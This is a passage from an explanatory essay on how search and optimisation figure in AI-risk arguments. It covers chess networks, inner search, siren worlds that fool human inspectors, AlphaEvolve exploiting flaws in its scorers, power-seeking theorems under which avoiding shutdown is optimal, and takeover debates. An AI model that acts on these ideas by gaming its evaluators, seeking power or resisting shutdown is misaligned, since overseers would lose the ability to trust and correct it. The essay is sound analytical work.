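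The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Memory cannot explain this, since nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. But its rating against other programs on the site was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

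They also ran a tournament between the programs. For AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, the table gives the result for the value network, which was the stronger of their two networks when used alone.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 2299 | not tested |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | not tested | 2935 |

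Searching added more than 400 rating points to both AlphaZero and Leela, with only 400 simulations per move. The transformer was rated 636 points below Stockfish, and by the usual rating formula a player that far behind is expected to score about one point in 40 games. The transformer also relied on some search. When its five best moves all seemed almost certain to win, it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game, so Stockfish chose among those moves instead.

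Networks have since become stronger. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network that plays at grandmaster level using only its policy. But people who want the strongest play still add search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both of which use search. These ratings are on a different scale from Lichess ratings, so they can't be compared directly with the Lichess rating of 2895.

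In some positions, learned judgement does better than a very large search. A fortress is a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break through, so the game is a draw despite that side's advantage. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela, using a transformer network, built a fortress against Stockfish. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still rated its position easily winning, and its estimate remained high for more than 100 moves. Looking further ahead did not help, because Stockfish kept its advantage in every line of play but could not convert it into a win. As with the mutilated chessboard, the result depended on a fact about all the continuations, although Leela's network recognised a pattern and did not prove anything.

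### Whether training produces internal search

A network that answers in one pass might still search internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argued that training could favour such networks, because training tends to prefer simple solutions and a search procedure with an objective is a compact way to produce the complicated behaviour some tasks need. The procedure can work out a response to each situation instead of storing one.

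*Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* replies that a short program can still take a lot of computation to run. One of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it at random until it is in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items. Human programmers like short programs because they are easier to write, but training adjusts the weights of a network that can do only a fixed amount of computation, perhaps 50 consecutive steps for each answer. Any computation used to compare candidates can't be used for better heuristics, so training may produce a large collection of rules of thumb.

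The essay makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as finding a way through randomly generated mazes. A network can't learn shortcuts from earlier mazes that would work in a new one, so it has to explore the alternatives.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objected that search means more than listing actions and evaluating them. He uses the word for any general method that takes a problem and returns a good plan, which he thinks people do mainly through subproblems and analogies. The essay's author would not call that very search-like, because a person may directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities. Part of the dispute is about what "search" means, as it was when Newell and Simon equated intelligence with heuristic search. Another commenter expected training to produce many heuristics and a small, efficient search that uses them, and the author agreed that networks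 may already do something like this.

There is some evidence for such a mixture. Erik Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that Leela's policy network represents its likely later moves, and that interfering with those representations makes its choice of move worse. In positions with a clear best line, a simple test of the network's internal activity identified the best move two turns ahead about 92 per cent of the time. This is a short look ahead along one promising line, much less extensive than the tree search that Leela runs outside the network.

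The argument from a fixed budget is also weaker for systems that can take many passes over one problem. Millidge notes that a language model can carry information forward in the text it writes, so a search could extend over many passes even if a single pass is too short to complete it. A model that writes out an attempt, finds a mistake and tries something else is already searching this way. Training that rewards correct answers to hard problems encourages this, since a learned mapping may not produce a good answer to a problem unlike any in the training data.

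This kind of search helps more when the system can judge its attempts well. A failed computer program or a broken step in a formal proof gives clear feedback. With seven heaps, the Nim program had no such guide, so even millions of simulations were little help.

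## Arguments about AI risk that depend on finding the best plan

Some arguments about AI risk start from what a perfect search would find, then apply the conclusion to systems that search imperfectly. Others require much less than a perfect search, so they would still hold even if AI never found a global optimum. A few arguments lead to the opposite conclusion, that hard problems will keep AI weak.

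### Sorting good plans from bad

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictionalised conversation between two AI safety researchers, considers an AI that writes plans but never acts on them. Suppose someone asks it for a plan to cure cancer. Most possible plans would fail. The character based on John Wentworth argues that most plans that would work involve acquiring many resources, and that most ways of doing so harm people, because human values are complicated and a plan is unlikely to respect them by accident. On this view, the danger comes from the difficulty of the task, regardless of which system searches for the plan.

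If harmful plans greatly outnumber harmless ones among those that work, a searcher that stops at the first workable plan will probably stop at a harmful one. This argument doesn't depend on either the universal claim or the practical one, but the proportion has to hold among the plans the searcher considers. A language model trained on human writing does not draw its plans at random from everything that could be written, so the proportion among its plans may be different.

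In the comments, the researcher Richard Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, but it clearly fails for chess. Ngo asked why curing cancer would be dangerous when winning at chess is not. One answer was that a chess program chooses only among legal moves, while harder tasks require actions in the wider world. Another commenter replied that an arbitrarily powerful optimiser would be dangerous even at chess, since it might seize more computers or drug its opponent. Ngo accepted this, but his question was about the first systems able to do a useful task. The answer depends on how those systems search, so counting all possible plans can't settle it.

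In the same discussion, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt doubted that the rarity of good plans matters much. Finding a good plan takes about 7 bits of optimisation power if one plan in a hundred is good, and about 33 bits if one in 10^10 is. Steinhardt argued that anyone who can tell good plans from bad can add an optimiser and find the good ones. He would be surprised if a method that could reach 50 bits then met a fundamental obstacle.

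Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, asked how this would work if judging one plan took ten hours of thought. In his own calculation, finding one good plan meant judging 10^8 plans on average, which would take 10^9 hours, or roughly 100,000 years. With Steinhardt's figure of 10^10 plans, it would take about 11 million years.

### Graded feedback

Steinhardt replied that the calculation assumes a judge who can only answer "good" or "bad". A judge who can also say which of two bad plans is better can guide the search toward good ones. His example was an experiment in which people taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by comparing pairs of attempts. The task would have been much harder if the figure had received approval only for complete backflips.

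Suppose a plan consists of 33 yes-or-no choices, only one combination is good, and evaluating each plan takes ten hours. If the judge can tell only whether the whole combination is right, the searcher has to try about 4 billion plans on average, which takes nearly 5 million years. But if every right choice makes the plan noticeably better, whatever the other choices are, the searcher can change one choice at a time and keep the improvements. This takes 34 evaluations, or about two weeks of continuous work.

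Steinhardt suggested two more ways to reduce the judging a person must do. The judge could mark which part of a plan was at fault, and a neural network could learn to imitate the judge, so that most evaluations would no longer need a person. Habryka agreed that comparisons help, but doubted that they would yield 33 bits in a reasonable time when each judgement takes ten hours. He also thought the original claim assumed away a large part of the P versus NP problem, and gave inverting a hash function as one counterexample.

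Steinhardt argued that P versus NP is a poor guide to machine learning, because the same reasoning would have predicted that neural networks could not be trained well. He restated his claim to cover most problems that come up in machine learning, given enough engineering work. He also conceded that 33 bits was far too optimistic, and thought it about as likely as not that the true number was between 1,000 and 100,000. Habryka found even the restated claim too strong. Anyone can tell that a self-driving car has crashed or that an AI has broken into a computer, but in 2022, when they wrote, it was very hard to build a car that never crashed or an AI that could break in. AI agents have since broken into some computers, which fits Steinhardt's expectation that the techniques would keep improving.

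The restated claim is a version of the practical claim, and the success of gradient descent supports it where feedback is graded. 30-bit parity and SHA-256 show how badly it can fail where feedback is all or nothing. Real plans probably involve both kinds of feedback. A drug that shrinks some tumours shows progress, but a plan missing one essential step may look no better than a plan missing ten.

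Judges also make mistakes. Suppose there are 10^10 harmful plans for every good one, and the judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. Then 10,000 harmful plans pass for every good one. A second check with the same error rate would leave only one harmful plan for every hundred good ones, if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. As another commenter objected, they usually are not, because a plan that has fooled one careful judge is more likely than most to fool the next.

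### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* is about options that are chosen because they deceive the people evaluating them. In his thought experiment, people choose the future by inspecting possible worlds and picking the one they like best. Their criteria include every test and follow-up question they can think of, but are still much simpler than a whole world. A siren world would seem irresistible to the inspectors while hiding terrible suffering. Armstrong first imagines an evil AI that designs such a world. He then removes the AI from the argument, because an unrestricted search through all possible worlds would find the same world even if nobody had designed it.

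A marketing world ranks first because everything in it serves to impress the inspectors, but it contains no deliberately hidden evil. Armstrong thinks a truly good world would be unlikely to outrank it, because happy people do not spend all day proving their happiness to a possible observer, while the inhabitants of a marketing world might.

For an unrestricted search, the argument needs the universal claim, because the problem arises at the very top of the ranking. Armstrong says that weaker searches avoid this problem. Choosing at random among all the worlds that inspectors would call "really great" would probably turn out well, because siren and marketing worlds are rare. Taking the best of a thousand random worlds would also be safe, but it would be very unlikely to produce a good world, and he guesses that finding one would require at least a trillion.

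Suppose one in 10^12 worlds is good and one in 10^21 is a marketing world. A search of 10^13 random worlds would find about ten good ones and would have a one in a hundred million chance of including a marketing world. A search of 10^22 would find about ten marketing worlds and would choose one of them. Armstrong also suggests considering only the results of 25 realistic yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33 million worlds. These are more likely than random worlds to be acceptable, and there are so few that they probably don't include a marketing world. This works only if none of the decisions hands control to an AI that is trying to impress the inspectors.

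Such limits are hard to rely on because nobody knows the true proportions, and real searches do not pick candidates at random. AlphaEvolve exploited errors in its scorers after examining a tiny fraction of the possible programs, because it kept building on whatever scored well. Heuristic search is therefore enough to cause a milder form of Armstrong's problem, in which the winning candidate fits the test better than it fits what people wanted.

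### A glass of water

*Most Functions Have Undesirable Global Extrema* applies similar reasoning to goals written as functions. If the goal is to maximize the probability that a particular glass is full of water, the best plan might be to take over the galaxy, find the place safest from astronomical accidents and build a huge protective structure around the glass. Adding conditions does not easily rule out such plans. For instance, an AI allowed only a few seconds to plan could make a copy of itself without the time limit. A long list of conditions is also hard to check, and a single mistake in it may make the maximum undesirable.

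A reader objected that finding a function's maximum can be very hard, and that a full glass of water seems to achieve the goal. The author agreed that many global maxima are unreachable, and revised the argument to say that the risk comes from bad outcomes that score highly and that the AI can bring about, which may be far from the maximum. The author also accepted that an AI content with a full glass might avoid the problem, but doubted that anyone knows how to build a powerful AI that does not maximise anything.

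The revised argument no longer needs the universal claim, but it also loses the support of the original observation, because knowing that the best conceivable plan involves the galaxy reveals little about which plan a limited system would find. If covering the glass keeps it full with a probability of 99.9 per cent, and the system can't think of anything better, it will cover the glass. Showing that the system is dangerous requires showing that it can find a harmful plan that scores higher than the harmless ones it has found.

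### Agents that do not seek an extreme

The AI researcher Alexander Turner rejects the assumption behind both arguments, that an AI looks for whatever scores highest on some evaluation. He points out that a reward function affects an agent in training only through the rewards it gives in situations that occur, so its scores for bizarre situations that never arise make no difference. Training might therefore produce an agent that cares about something directly. Similarly, a child who wants to learn a lot at school, but doesn't want to maximise the teacher's estimate of how much they have learned, has no reason to look for ways to fool the teacher.

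One critic replied that an agent with such values would still compare plans, and that a flaw in its values could lead it to choose a bad one. Small mistakes in training could introduce the flaw. For example, people who mean to reward an AI for being near diamonds might sometimes reward it for being near an imitation. Turner answered that avoiding mistakes in the situations that arise during training is far easier than writing a reward function that is right about every possible situation.

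Turner's account of reward fits how gradient descent works, since each update uses only examples from training. If he is right about the resulting agents, siren worlds and galactic plans for a glass of water are poor models of how trained AI would behave. But his account does not settle how hard a trained agent will search for plans that satisfy its own values, or how far those values will differ from the ones its designers intended.

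### A box that always finds the maximum

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, deliberately assumes the universal claim in *Aligning a toy model of optimization*. He imagines a magic box that takes any function that scores n-bit strings and returns the highest-scoring string, using only n times the compute needed to score one string. For 100-bit strings, this is the compute for 100 evaluations instead of about 10^30. Like Arbital's time machine, the box would make encryption keys easy to find. It would also quickly solve the travelling salesman problem, so a real computer could match it only if P = NP.

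Using the box twice is enough to build a dangerous AI. The first use finds a program that predicts the data from a set of sensors, including a reward channel. The second finds the policy that earns the most reward according to that program. If the policy plans far ahead, it may acquire influence over the world to secure its reward. Christiano asks whether someone with the same box could build an AI that is just as capable but still responds to people's instructions.

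The assumption simplifies the problem by removing the question of whether training will succeed. It also makes safety tests much more powerful. If people can reliably recognise bad behaviour, they can use the box to find the input on which a given policy behaves worst. If the policy behaves well on that input, it behaves well on every input. Christiano thinks that even a proof that the task is impossible would be useful, because it would show what a solution for real systems has to do differently.

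The model leaves out the fact that real training is gradual. Christiano's proposal for safe training, iterated amplification, uses each version of an AI to help supervise the next. The box returns a finished policy with no earlier versions, so this method would need a separate use of the box at each stage. The safe AI would then need many more uses of the box than the dangerous one, which needs only two. Christiano thinks systems that improve by small steps may well be easier to make safe, so he would regard an impossibility proof for the box as only slightly bad news for machine learning.

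If heuristic search replaces the box, the dangerous AI becomes less capable, but the safety test also becomes weaker, because a search that finds no bad input no longer proves that none exists. For example, ordinary use of KataGo had not exposed the ring trap.

### Optimal policies and power

The best-known theorem about power-seeking is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Turner and colleagues, and it assumes perfect agents. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, explains the result before criticising its use in arguments about AI risk. The theorem defines the power of a state s as

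Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) is the total reward an optimal agent would collect from that state onwards. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power is the ability to do well in future, whatever the goal turns out to be.

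The theorem compares two states by shuffling the rewards among the states. If the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from the other, the first state has more power than the second under at least as many shuffles as it has less. A related theorem implies that actions which keep more options open tend to be optimal. Shutdown usually leaves only one future, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions.

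For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room, where it can stay permanently in any one of three states. Shutdown and the three states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so an optimal agent enters the room in the other 18.

If an agent would end up in a random state in the room, entering is better on average in only 12 of the 24 orders, so the agent has no overall tendency to avoid shutdown. But if the agent can compare two randomly chosen states in the room and take the better one, entering is better in 18 of the 24 orders, the same number as for the optimal agent.

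Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to agents that are not optimal. They required only that the agent be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing a setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it to different outcomes. The agent that compares two states meets this condition, but the agent that ends up in a random state does not, because no change to the rewards can direct it to a particular state in the room. If many more outcomes require power than do not, most settings will lead a retargetable agent to seek power.

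With more options, the agent needs even less of the optimal agent's ability. In one example from the same online discussion as Steinhardt's argument, an agent can either fix its whole future at once or choose among 10,000 options at each of 49 further steps, which leaves 10^196 possible futures. No agent could examine them all, but if every ranking of the futures is equally likely, the best of a thousand random ones beats the fixed future with probability 1,000/1,001. The tendency can disappear when the agent can't find the useful options, as in the case with 10^(10^10) actions described at the start.

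A 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which Thorstad also examines, divides the universe into regions. An agent that does not care about a region will take its resources whenever they produce a gain elsewhere. Even an agent that cares about the region will take them if the gain is large enough. If the most it could lose in the region is worth 5 units, and the resources are worth 8 elsewhere, leaving the region alone is never optimal. The proof concerns optimal strategies, but an ordinary planner would only have to compare these two values to see that taking the resources is better than leaving them.

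### From power to catastrophe

Thorstad argues that these theorems fall well short of showing that AI is likely to disempower humanity. That conclusion requires many kinds of agent to pursue power so strongly that they would accept a catastrophe to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Avoiding shutdown is also far less than permanent control over humanity.

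He also objects that the theorems leave out the designers. Shuffling the rewards shows what would happen if nobody used judgement in choosing them. In the model with regions, people could give a high weight to the region where humans live, and the agent would bring resources to them. An AI with even moderate moral understanding might not choose harmful options just because there are many of them, in the same way that a decent person is not likely to harm an old lady just because there are more ways to harm her than to help her.

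Thorstad's Dreamland Problem applies the counting argument to a case where it favours harmless behaviour. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. With six such states in place of shutdown, the small example above would have nine states, and a harmless one would be best in two-thirds of the orders. Defenders of the theorem could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the harmless states are all much the same, but they would then have to discuss what agents value instead of counting states. If they accept the result, it follows that designers have a simple way to make an AI harmless, which is to add enough of these states.

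None of these objections depends on the agent being a poor optimiser, and Thorstad's would apply even to a perfect one. An agent can tend to keep its options open with only a modest ability to choose among them. The dispute is therefore mainly about goals. Thorstad is right that counting reward functions cannot establish what goals trained systems will have. However, designers may have less control than his reply about the weights suggests, because networks with the same training loss can behave differently on new inputs. This is a reason to be uncertain about an AI's goals, but it does not make every possible goal equally likely.

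### Hard problems as a limit on AI

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, used the difficulty of optimisation to argue against the idea of a sudden takeover by a rapidly improving AI. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, quotes his argument. Naam says that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet the field is still hard because the computation needed grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Even the fastest and least accurate methods need four times the computation when the molecule doubles in size. He also says that some important cases of protein folding are exponentially difficult, and that designing intelligence may be similar.

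Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team. This is about 70 per cent of the AI's own level, so Naam concludes that there would be no runaway improvement. Gwern objects that the AI could easily match its own level by copying itself. The calculation also assumes a fixed amount of computing, but an AI that needed more could try to acquire it.

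Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, makes a more cautious version of the argument. He points out that even exponential growth in performance cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster, and that no amount of growth can make an undecidable problem decidable. He grants that many of these results concern the worst case and that AI mostly relies on heuristics. But he expects heuristics to have fundamental limits too, which would leave some classes of problem that even a superhuman intelligence could not solve approximately.

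In 2016 Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and argued only against a runaway increase in intelligence. For example, if each improvement is half as large as the one before, a system can improve forever without doubling its original intelligence. Gwern responds to arguments of this kind that an increase with a limit could still end far above human ability.

An AI's inability to find the best plan for every problem would not show that it will stay weak, because people cannot solve hard problems perfectly either. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, says that robots would not need fast solutions to arbitrary NP problems to defeat humanity. He says they would only need to be smarter than people, with "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us.

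Gwern lists several ways around a hardness result. A searcher can accept an approximate answer, use randomness, or specialise in the instances that arise in practice. It can also change the problem. For example, putting barcodes on a warehouse floor can let a robot that navigates badly manage well enough. More computing power also helps, but not much with exact methods. If the Held–Karp method can handle about 40 cities, a computer a thousand times faster would let it handle only about nine more.

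The complexity argument also assumes that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards. Gwern's counterexample is a match between the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, and Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882. Under the rating formula, Komodo's expected score is 94 per cent in each game. If it won 94 per cent of the games and lost the rest, it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Small advantages can also accumulate in business or investment, but how often this happens in practice is an empirical question outside the scope of complexity theory.

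### What AlphaFold shows about protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes. Finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in simplified models of proteins. Yet many small proteins fold in less than a second, so they can't be trying every shape. Evolution has favoured chains that fold quickly and reliably, so natural proteins are a small subset of possible chains that are unusually easy to fold.

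AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. It was trained on known structures, and it also compares a protein with its relatives in other species, because positions in the chain that tend to mutate together are often close in the folded shape. AlphaFold thus relies heavily on amortised optimisation and on a regularity that the worst-case theory leaves out.

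AlphaFold's success is strong evidence against using NP-hardness to predict that a practical problem will stay unsolved. It supports the practical claim for natural proteins that resemble known ones. But AlphaFold does not prove that a predicted shape has the lowest possible energy, and it gives no guarantee for an arbitrary chain of amino acids. It is also less reliable for proteins that have few known relatives or that change shape as they work. Naam's point about exact simulation still stands, because AlphaFold predicts the final shape without simulating the physics of folding.

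Serpins, a family of proteins that block certain enzymes, work in a shape that is not their lowest-energy one. A perfect energy minimiser would therefore predict the wrong shape for them, while a program trained on observed structures could predict the right one.

### Planning in an unpredictable world

Another reason to expect limits is that the world may be too unpredictable for long plans to be worth much. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, distinguish short-term goals from long-term strategies. People can judge the result of a short-term goal, such as a piece of software, on its own merits, but nobody can confidently judge a long-term strategy, such as a company's or a country's, until after it has been carried out. They expect AI to have a large advantage in short-term work and a much smaller one in strategy.

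Their argument is based on chaos. Suppose small errors in a forecast double every day. Measurements a thousand times more precise would then extend the forecast by only about ten days. Beyond some point, even the most sophisticated planner can predict no better than a simple rule of thumb. This argument could hold even if the universal claim is true. A searcher might find the plan with the highest expected score, but that plan might be only slightly better than one an experienced person would choose.

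Barak and Edelman conclude that the relevant contest is between AI with long-term goals and people helped by short-term AI. They compare a company run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers, and doubt that the first would have an overwhelming advantage. As evidence that strategy depends less on raw cognitive skill, they cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance exams. Men who became doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.85 for chief executives of large companies and 0.6 for mayors.

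The scores are weak evidence about AI. They cover only the human range, and boards and voters choose leaders partly for other qualities, such as ambition and charm. A planner can also cope with an unpredictable world by revising its plan often and keeping resources in reserve, as the power-seeking theorems would lead one to expect. But people with AI assistants could do the same, so unpredictability does not clearly favour either side.

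Barak and Edelman observed that reinforcement learning had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, but they wrote before developers began using it extensively to train language models. It has since worked well in mathematics and programming, where quick automatic checks make the tasks short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense. Success at these tasks is not yet evidence of skill at strategies that take years to judge.

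### How close biology comes to the optimum

How far AI can surpass human ability depends partly on how close evolution has already come to the best possible design. In an online debate, one side argued that cells, eyes and brains are close to physical limits. The vertebrate eye, for instance, has nerve cells in front of its light-sensitive cells. This saves space and lets the retina compress images before sending them down a narrow optic nerve, although it looks like a mistake. Birds of prey, which have eyes of this kind, have the sharpest vision of any animal.

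The other side replied that no animal gets energy by nuclear fusion, which releases tens of millions of times as much energy per kilogram as food does. They also pointed out that humans need vitamin C in their diet because their ancestors lost a working gene for making it. Defenders of biology answered that a machine the size of a cell may be unable to use fusion. The two sides were partly comparing different search spaces. Evolution proceeds by small changes to DNA, each of which has to survive, so it may come close to a local optimum and still miss designs that an engineer could reach.

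Even if the brain made the best possible use of its 20 watts, AI could exceed human ability by using more power. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses 50 million times as much. It may use that power far less efficiently than a brain does, but its owners can add memory and run many copies of the same program at once, neither of which is possible with a brain.
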